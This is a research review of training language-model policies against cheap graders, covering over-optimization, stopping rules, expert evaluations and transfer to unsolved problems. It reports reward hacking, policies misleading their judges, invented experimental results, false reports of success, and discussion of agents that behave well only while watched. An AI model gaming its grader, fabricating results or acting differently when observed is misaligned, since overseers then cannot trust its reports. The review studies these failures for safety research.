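5. If the expert's average has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the loop starts again from the first step with new rubrics. Otherwise, the policy trains for another 50 steps.

After the first round, further rubrics added little. Ye and Benton suspect that once the policy has optimized against a grader, the grader's judgement is harder to correct by changing its instructions. Haiku 4.5 was also a reasonable grader with a simple prompt, which left less for a rubric to improve. In a second setting, where the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, the cheap grader alone achieved only 8% of the possible gain, compared with up to 35% with updated rubrics.

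Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights instead of its instructions. The cheap grader learned to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, starting with 3,000 gradings of the initial policy's plans. After every 250 steps of training, the expert graded 1,500 new plans, and the grader learned from those too. This recovered the whole gain, and doubling the number of gradings gave the same result. A small initial set of examples may not be enough, since in the story setting the grader's agreement with the expert fell at first and improved only after more training.

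The expert's written feedback seems to matter more than the scores. In the story setting, the researchers trained another grader to predict only the expert's scores, using as many gradings as their most thorough version. The policy over-optimized against this score-only grader within 200 steps in every round. With the thorough version, which learned from full critiques, the policy trained for 800 steps between updates and recovered the whole gain. Graders that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as graders that learned from the same amount of complete feedback.

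A likely reason is that a low score doesn't show what was wrong, so a grader can attribute it to the wrong feature. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the grader trained on scores also gave its number without first writing a critique. Either way, an expert with limited time should probably spend it explaining what is wrong with a plan instead of deciding between a 62 and a 65.

### Falling agreement as a warning

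Ye and Benton also derive a test of whether a grader still points in the right direction. Suppose one update changes the probability of each attempt $y$ in proportion to its current probability and its advantage $A(y)$ under the cheap grader:

$$\Delta \pi(y) \approx \eta \, \pi(y) \, A(y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the expert would give attempt $y$ the score $R(y)$, the average expert score changes by

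$$\sum_y \Delta \pi(y) \, R(y) \approx \eta \; \mathbb{E}\left[A(y) \, R(y)\right]$$

Training helps as long as this average product is positive, meaning the cheap grader's advantages and the expert's scores tend to rise together.

In the hospital example, suppose the expert would give A, B, C and D scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The first grader gave them advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the average product of advantage and expert score is $1.12/4 = 0.28$, and the update improves the policy. Grading by word overlap gave them advantages of −0.1, +1.7, −0.9 and −0.6, so the average product is about −0.12, and the update makes the policy worse in the expert's view.

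In the experiments, agreement between the graders fell during training, usually faster for graders that were easier to exploit. But the formula often predicted an improvement while the expert's score was dropping, possibly because it assumes small, smooth changes, while real declines can be sudden, for example when the policy starts to write incoherent or extremely long text. Measuring agreement cleanly also took about 1,000 expert gradings, ten times as many as each check of the average score. A fall in agreement is a reason to look more closely, but positive agreement doesn't prove that training is still helping.

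Once a policy had over-optimized, correcting the grader often didn't restore its performance. In the story setting, restarting from the original policy recovered the full gain with a grader from the second or third round, which had learned from the policy's later attempts, but not with the first round's grader. The gradings from a failed run are therefore worth keeping.

Occasional correct rewards don't solve the problem either. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers alternated between a grader with an exploitable flaw and a perfectly reliable one. When they used the reliable grader every tenth step, progress that would have stalled permanently was sometimes only delayed, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a complete collapse. Even then, the policy kept producing the text that exploited the flaw.

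Ye and Benton's results have important limits. Their expert was a language model, and in the story setting its scores for the same text varied by 4 to 5 points. They ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. "The whole gain" means doing as well as a policy trained directly on the stronger model's scores. No human judged whether the experiment plans were better. Even with the strong model as the grader, longer training made the policy's output collapse into repetition, and the researchers chose the stopping point by hand.

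Even a tenth of the gradings is a lot of work for human experts. The 3,000 initial gradings would take 2,250 hours at the 45 minutes that Goel and colleagues allowed for each comparison of two plans. Checking 100 plans takes 75 hours, so most developers who rely on human experts have time for a few checks but not for training a grader this way.

### When to stop

Every check is noisy. If the scores of individual plans have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 100 plans has a standard error of 1 point. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a drop of one point could easily be chance. Grading attempts at the same 100 tasks each time reduces the noise, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

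One solution is to wait for a second drop in a row. If the policy's quality has stopped changing and the errors are independent, a score is lower than the previous one half the time. Two drops in a row happen by chance only a sixth of the time, because three scores can come in six equally likely orders and only one is descending. They are even less likely while the policy is improving.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on simulated training runs, some over-optimized and some healthy. Stopping after two consecutive drops caught 99% of the over-optimized runs and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping after one drop risked ending more healthy runs. Waiting for four almost never stopped a run, but that result depends on how often the developer checks. The simulation checked quality after every 15% of training, and quality peaked more than halfway through,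 so there was rarely time for four drops. Real curves are also less regular than simulated ones. Still, if the developer saves the best checkpoint, the only downside of waiting for the second drop is some extra computing time.

The rule misses cases where the held-out score levels off without falling, which can happen. A developer should also stop if the training score has kept rising over several checks while the held-out score has not improved.

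The held-out grader can fail too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that some policies learned to mislead even the strong model that was checking them. People therefore have to read some of the attempts.

Software can help them choose which attempts to read. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test environment with graders that researchers deliberately biased, and an automated system that looks for exploitation in the policy's outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, such a system flagged all six exploited runs without access to the grader. In another study they review, a model looking for cheating in programming tasks did better when it compared ten attempts at once, but it still missed most of the subtler cases, so if a model finds no cheating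 in a run, that is weak evidence that there was none.

These findings suggest the following routine for a run of a few hundred steps:

1. Before training, experts grade about 100 of the starting policy's attempts. The developer chooses the held-out grader that agrees with them best, preferably from a different developer than the training grader. The developer also calculates the exposure of known empty and evasive answers on the hardest tasks, and corrects the grader if any of them earns about one reward per step or more.
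2. Every 20 steps, the policy attempts the same 100 tasks, which are not part of the training set. Both graders score the attempts, with separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, specificity and cost, and the developer records the average length.
3. At every check, the held-out grader also compares the new attempts with the starting policy's, without the rubric or the reference solution.
4. At every third check, and whenever the two graders' scores move in opposite directions, experts read about 20 attempts. Half are a random sample, and half are attempts that the training grader rated much higher than the held-out grader did. At 45 minutes each, this takes 15 hours.
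5. Training stops when the held-out score has dropped twice in a row or has stalled for four checks while the training score rose. It also stops if the experts find that the policy is gaining points through padding, invented results or another trick.
6. The developer returns to the checkpoint with the best held-out score. To continue, the developer first corrects the rubric or the grader using the experts' comments. If the scores soon separate again, it is better to restart from the original policy with the corrected grader.

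The table applies the stopping rule to an invented run.

| Step | Training grader | Held-out grader | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 46% | 29% | Continue |
| 100 | 50% | 31% | Continue and save as the best checkpoint |
| 120 | 54% | 30% | First drop, continue |
| 140 | 57% | 28% | Second drop, stop and return to step 100 |

The 31% at step 100 is probably a slight overestimate. The developer chose this checkpoint because it had the highest of several noisy scores, and the highest score is more likely than the others to be inflated by luck. Measuring the policy's true performance requires tasks that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

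## Testing what the model has learned

A policy can score higher on new tasks without getting better at research. It may have learned to fool the grader, to imitate the style of the reference solutions, or to guess what researchers in a field usually do. A held-out grader can catch a policy that fools the training grader. But if the held-out grader also measures closeness to the reference, it still gives full marks for correctly guessing what the experts did, whether or not that was the best approach.

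Suppose training changes how often the policy in the hospital example writes each kind of answer. The table combines the similarity scores from the first version of the example with an expert's quality scores.

| Attempt | Similarity | Expert's score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: even out the scanners and retrain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% | 35% |
| B: replace the new hospital's scanner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% | 25% |
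| C: image the same patients on both machines | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% | 10% |
| D: more analysis would help | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

The average similarity rises from 0.32 to 0.42, while the average expert score falls from 0.44 to 0.41. The policy now proposes the expert's remedy more often, but mostly in place of the equally good test C, and it gives the wrong diagnosis more often.

Some evidence suggests that research proposals closer to human work are usually better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025, then scored how closely these matched what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. In a blinded review by experts, the AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. Most of these unusual proposals were apparently weak ideas, not good ones that people had overlooked, so a grader that marks them down is usually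 right. But nobody had trained these models to raise the score. Training can break the link between closeness and quality, because it favours any proposal that scores well, including bad ones that closely resemble human work.

### Expert comparisons of research plans

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare the plans their 30-billion-parameter model wrote before and after training. The plans addressed 100 research goals drawn from papers that two leading conferences had selected for special presentation, roughly the top 2%. Three experts on the topic judged each pair of plans, and they weren't asked how closely either plan matched the original paper.

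| Question | Trained policy's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan would be more useful to an average graduate student pursuing the goal? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements in the goal? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results if someone followed it exactly? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates the question more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do, how and why? | 43.7% |
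| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

The experts found the trained policy's plans more thorough but harder to carry out. They noted that these plans often included rigorous checks that the goal only implied, while the starting model's plans were simpler but often were vague or broke a stated constraint. The experts rated overall usefulness by imagining a student following each plan, so these ratings already reflect the drawbacks. The average rating was 7.31 out of 10 for the starting model and 7.89 for the trained policy. A score of 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes that a student could mostly follow, with some further human insight.

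Since the experts considered 84% of the checklist items necessary, an average of 1.6 items per ten-item checklist rewarded something optional.

This is good evidence that the plans improved, because people judged them without using the training grader. However, nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% figure for better results is a forecast, and such forecasts were too high for AI-written ideas in the study with 43 researchers. Both plans in Goel and colleagues' comparison came from a model, so a general bias towards AI-written text would cancel out, but a bias towards plans with many safeguards would still favour the trained model, because training had made its plans more elaborate.

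The experts also didn't compare the plans with what the papers' authors had done. The study therefore shows that the policy improved, but not how close its plans came to an expert's.

Carrying out both plans for ten goals would take about 2,000 hours at the earlier study's average of 103 hours per plan. That is nine times as long as the whole expert comparison took. A developer could start with goals whose experiments a machine can run.

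### Outside tests of predicted insights

The human evidence for GIANTS-4B, the insight-prediction policy, is more limited. He-Yueya and colleagues asked doctoral students only how close each insight in a pair was to the real idea, and the students preferred GIANTS-4B's in 26 of the 29 pairs that weren't ties (89.7%). This confirms that the policy got better at the task it was trained on, but not that its insights were better research.

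In a separate study, two doctoral students rated 15 pairs of insights for conceptual clarity and engineering complexity. They found GIANTS-4B's insights much clearer than the starting model's and about as complex to implement. A clear idea is easier for a researcher to test, but it can still be wrong. GIANTS-4B may have learned some of its clarity from the reference statements, which a strong model had written to a standard format.

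He-Yueya and colleagues then used SciJudge, the citation predictor, as a judge that isn't given the reference. They showed it each pair of insights in both orders and discarded inconsistent verdicts. SciJudge picked GIANTS-4B's insight over the starting model's in 68% of comparisons. This result is independent of the similarity reward, but SciJudge is a weak judge. It did hardly better than guessing on IdeaRewardBench's peer-review pairs, and these short insights look different from the abstracts it was trained on.

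Reading the outputs shows things that these percentages don't measure. In one of He-Yueya and colleagues' examples, one parent paper shows that reinforcement learning helps a model find correct answers more efficiently without giving it new reasoning abilities, and the other describes a gate that filters the model's attention. The starting model asserted that such a gate could expand what a model can reason about, which goes beyond both papers. GIANTS-4B suggested more modestly that the gate might affect how well reinforcement learning works. However, it introduced part of this idea with "The results suggest", although neither paper's summary mentions a test of it.

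### A test weighted by citations

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave their 8-billion-parameter policy a research goal from a computer science paper and had it propose an idea. A strong model then read the goal, the paper's real idea and the policy's idea, and judged whether the policy's idea was impactful compared with the real one. An idea like C in the hospital example could pass without resembling the paper's.

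The policy's reward came from a model that sorts ideas into five classes by predicted citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more, so the policy had not trained on closeness either. The reward model picked the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. The table shows how often each evaluator judged the policy's ideas impactful.

| Evaluator | Starting model | After copying real ideas | After reinforcement learning |
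|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators rank the policy trained with reinforcement learning first. Their scores for the same ideas differ so much, from 20% to 82%, that only the ranking is informative.

Kale and colleagues also gave more credit for ideas that held up against highly cited papers. If $z_i$ is 1 when idea $i$ passes and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the citation class of the real paper, from 0 to 4, the average score over $N$ tasks is

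$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,(y_i + 1)$$

They report 0.398 for the starting model and 0.763 for the final policy, by majority vote, out of a possible 2.93. These figures don't fit the formula. The final policy passed on 3,860 of 7,472 tasks, so its average should be at least about 0.93, even if all of those passes were against the least cited papers. The figures would make sense if the calculation had left out the "+ 1". The final policy would then have scored 40% of a possible 1.93 or so. That is below its unweighted pass rate of 51.7%, which would mean that its ideas did better against rarely cited papers than against influential ones.

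The paper's sample output also shows a problem that the scores don't capture. Given the goal of improving systems that detect fake faces, such as photographs held up to a camera, the final policy proposed a new system and wrote that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built it. Kale and colleagues present this idea as one that counted as impactful. Bou and colleagues' policy similarly invented preliminary findings for grant abstracts. A developer can check for this directly, because any result given for an experiment that is still only proposed must be made up.

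Kale and colleagues criticize SciJudge's training because it compared papers with different goals, so the model could rely on cues such as a topic's popularity. In the GIANTS-4B comparison, both insights came from the same two parent papers, so differences in topic matter less, but differences in phrasing could still have influenced the verdict.

### Authors grading work on their own unpublished questions

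*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole research projects, not only plans, using a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, does the research and writes its own paper. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade it as they would a conference submission. Because the original paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up or remember the answer.

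The researchers used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other is about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for model calls and additional credit for graphics processors.

| Criterion | Personas | Data for tables |
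|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled all the engineering apart from one software bug, and the original authors were impressed with the literature reviews. They noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents were poor at judging when they had solved a problem adequately. They dropped promising hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and then presented these failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, called the conclusion that no useful signal exists "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than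 half of their budget for model calls unspent.

A grader that compared only the proposed directions with the authors' would probably have scored these agents highly. The agents went wrong later, when they had to decide how much evidence was enough and when to start again. Policies trained on goals and solutions from published papers get little practice at such decisions, because papers usually leave out the failed attempts.

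The agents could also request AI reviews of their drafts. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the reviewer built into the agent's own system never recommended acceptance, and its reviews covered many of the flaws that human graders later criticized. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer of this kind could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning, but note that this one may reject everything. Its false positive rate on these papers was zero, but nobody can measure its false negative rate because the test included no good papers. If it also rejected every good paper, it would be useless for training.

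Two papers are a very small sample. However, a second run on one of them, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in similar ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five papers by agents that chose their own questions. Two AI reviewers gave these papers 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. These scores are weaker evidence than the authors' verdicts because the reviewers were models.

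Neither study compares a model before and after training on expert solutions. A developer could do that by giving the same unpublished questions to the starting model and the trained model, then asking the authors to compare the two results without knowing which model produced each. Bias against AI-written work would then affect both equally. The authors might still favour whichever result is closer to their own, so an outside expert should judge the pairs as well.

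### Why the skill may not carry over to unsolved problems

Every test so far uses questions that experts have answered. Developers mainly want help with questions that nobody has answered, which have no solution to compare the model's work with.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between a *training proxy* and a *true task*. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two look similar, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, a policy can become excellent at predicting their results and still design bad experiments. When a policy trains on expert solutions, the proxy is to reproduce experts' findings, and the true task is to make new discoveries.

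They worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. Their historical example is the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. A policy trained to match those physicists' solutions would have learned to assume it too. Physicists eventually corrected the error through experiments. An error in alignment research may be more dangerous, because a mistaken safety assessment can lead a company to release a harmful system before anyone notices the mistake.

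In the paper, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute say they expect undetected errors even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. They give several reasons why such errors could be harder to find in AI research than in human research.

Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose 20% of a policy's plans have an obvious flaw, another 5% have a subtle one, and reviewers catch only the obvious flaws. At first they catch four out of five flawed plans. If training eliminates the obvious flaws, they catch none of the flawed plans that remain. A correct reference solution reduces this risk, because a subtle error may lead to a conclusion that contradicts the expert's, but unsolved problems have no reference solution.

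AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model being tested what the test is for. Agents also produce a lot of work quickly, which puts reviewers under pressure. Some future arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

Finally, many AI-written papers can share one mistake. Suppose ten papers support the safety of a system, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions, and a policy trained on one set of expert solutions may also share the experts' assumptions.

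These are only reasons to expect a problem, but Bowkis and colleagues also cite figures showing that current models do misrepresent their own work. On impossible programming tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. These figures include only the errors that people detected, and it is much harder to find out how many go undetected.

### Training habits instead of opinions

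In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer (2025) argues that developers can keep AI trained on human judgements from only repeating human mistakes by rewarding good habits of inquiry instead of agreement with the grader. The grader then only needs to recognize whether the AI is improving its beliefs in a sensible way, which doesn't require knowing the answer.

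Developers would give agents research questions and score how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. Graders should have no strong opinions on these questions. Clymer's example of a suitable question is how student loan policies affect university enrolment, as opposed to whether guns should be legal. Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them debate important decisions.

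In the hospital example, a grader following this approach might rank C above A, although A scores higher when graded against the expert's solution. The policy hasn't seen the data, so the cause given in A can only be a lucky guess, while C proposes a test that would show whether that guess is right.

Clymer requires only that the agents reach better conclusions than people would, not that they reason perfectly. As a starting point, developers could train agents to imitate the most reasonable people from every ideological camp. To check whether the training works, Clymer suggests withholding everything published after 2020 and testing whether the agents can make superhuman forecasts and rediscover key results in major fields, including alignment research from 2020 to 2025.

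Clymer acknowledges that the argument depends on a strong condition. The agents must already be trying to do their job honestly, and they must keep trying as the research gets harder. An agent that is really after a high score would show good habits while people can check for them and drop them once people can't.

Readers raised further objections in the comments. One is that an agent might be neither honest nor scheming, but have unstable goals that depend on its surroundings, and a group of such agents may not correct one another. Another is that an agent that can tell whether people know how to evaluate its work could behave well only when they do. Hiding that information might require withholding so much knowledge that the agent becomes a poor research assistant. Rediscovering results from after 2020 would show that the agents are capable, but not whether they report honestly on questions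 that nobody can check.

The grader must also be able to recognize good habits. The agents in the shadow evaluations ran controls, recorded their failures and hedged their claims, all of which look like careful research, but they still drew conclusions from tests that were far too small.

### Judging the process behind an answer

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes between evaluating an AI's output and evaluating the process that produced it. Similarity scores, checklists and expert comparisons evaluate outputs. Process-focused evaluation tries to establish how the AI works and whether it will behave the same way on tasks where people can't judge its output well.

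Developers can test what a model has learned by running experiments on its behaviour or by inspecting its internal workings. For a policy trained on expert solutions, a simple behavioural experiment would be to change the evidence in a task and see whether the conclusion changes. In the hospital example, a developer could add that both hospitals use the same type of scanner. A policy that reasons from the evidence should become less confident that scanners are to blame, while one that has memorized a common explanation would give the same answer. The developer can write many variations without solving the research problem, so this test also works on unsolved problems.

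Carlsmith thinks behavioural experiments could be very powerful, as long as the AI isn't deliberately manipulating the evidence about how it will behave. An AI that does manipulate this evidence could pass every behavioural test, so detecting this kind of deception is especially important.

Some kinds of research need more process-focused evaluation than others. If the model proposes a method for detecting lies, people can test it on models they have trained to lie. In conceptual research, experiments and formal proofs don't help much, so people can only think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate, but hopes that AI that is good at empirical research can help improve the methods for evaluating it.

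Even experts can verify some answers more easily than others. If a policy reports a flaw in a safety plan, an expert can check whether it is real, but to verify a report of no flaws, the expert would have to search the plan independently. A developer can test whether the policy misses flaws by planting known ones in sound plans and counting how many it finds, though this covers only the kinds of flaws that somebody thought to plant.

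### Choosing between safety proposals

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

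The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher, agreed with them about which was better 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models' agreement rates were all consistent with guessing, and the lowest was about 41%.

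With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, so even the best result is only slightly better than chance. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs involve only 50 proposals and some appear in up to ten pairs. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which suggests that the result isn't just luck. These scores are from August, and newer models may do better.

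Before discussion and without any selection, the researchers behind the 77% figure agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal (17%) or not knowing about earlier work (9%), which more care could fix. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. One expert's reference solution can contain the same kind of personal judgement, and a policy that trains on it will learn that judgement along with the facts.

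Two of the models' weaknesses matter for training. Each proposal responded to a question, and models gave too much credit for answering it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs. When they showed models examples of the researchers' earlier choices, some models looked for techniques that a particular researcher liked, which is the habit of matching opinions that Clymer wants to avoid.

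Baig and colleagues recommend their test for checking whether a training method improves research judgement. It can detect only large improvements. If training changes a model's choice on 30% of the pairs, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3}{92}} \approx 0.057$$

so a gain of less than 11 points could be chance. The test also measures whether a model can recognize a good proposal, and a policy may learn to write better proposals without getting better at choosing between them, or the reverse.

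Researchers have since published several related tests. *rTaste* (2026) covers the early-stage judgement of research agents, and *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' choices about experiments with those of human experts. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models choose between possible next steps for machine learning papers in 80 comparisons. The scoring doesn't assume that the authors' choice was right, and it separates cases where a model consistently chooses the other option from cases where its choice is unstable. A developer could score a trained policy the same way and ask experts to read the consistent disagreements, which are more likely to include sound alternatives.

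### Measuring the carry-over directly

Nobody can grade a policy on unsolved problems in the usual way, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. The first is research that experts completed after the policy's training data ends, because the answers are known but weren't in that data. The second is tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Developers can train the policy on these with non-expert graders, then have experts check the result.

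Transfer between fields, which the research-plan and insight experiments both found, is encouraging but doesn't answer the question, because the new fields' problems were no harder to solve or grade than the old ones. A better test would vary the difficulty. The developer trains the policy on older and easier problems, then sorts recent ones by how long they took experts to solve. At each level, one grader measures closeness to the real solution, and experts compare the trained policy's attempts with the starting model's without seeing that solution. The results might look like this invented example:

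| Time the experts needed | Gain in similarity, on a scale from 1 to 10 | Experts prefer the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | +1.2 | 70% |
| Months | +1.0 | 61% |
| Years | +0.8 | 51% |

In this case, the policy still predicts the experts' solutions better on the hardest problems, but experts no longer prefer its work to what it produced before. The developer would have little reason to expect an improvement on problems that nobody has solved. If the preference stayed near 70% at every level of difficulty, that would be a good sign but not proof, since people have solved every problem in the test.
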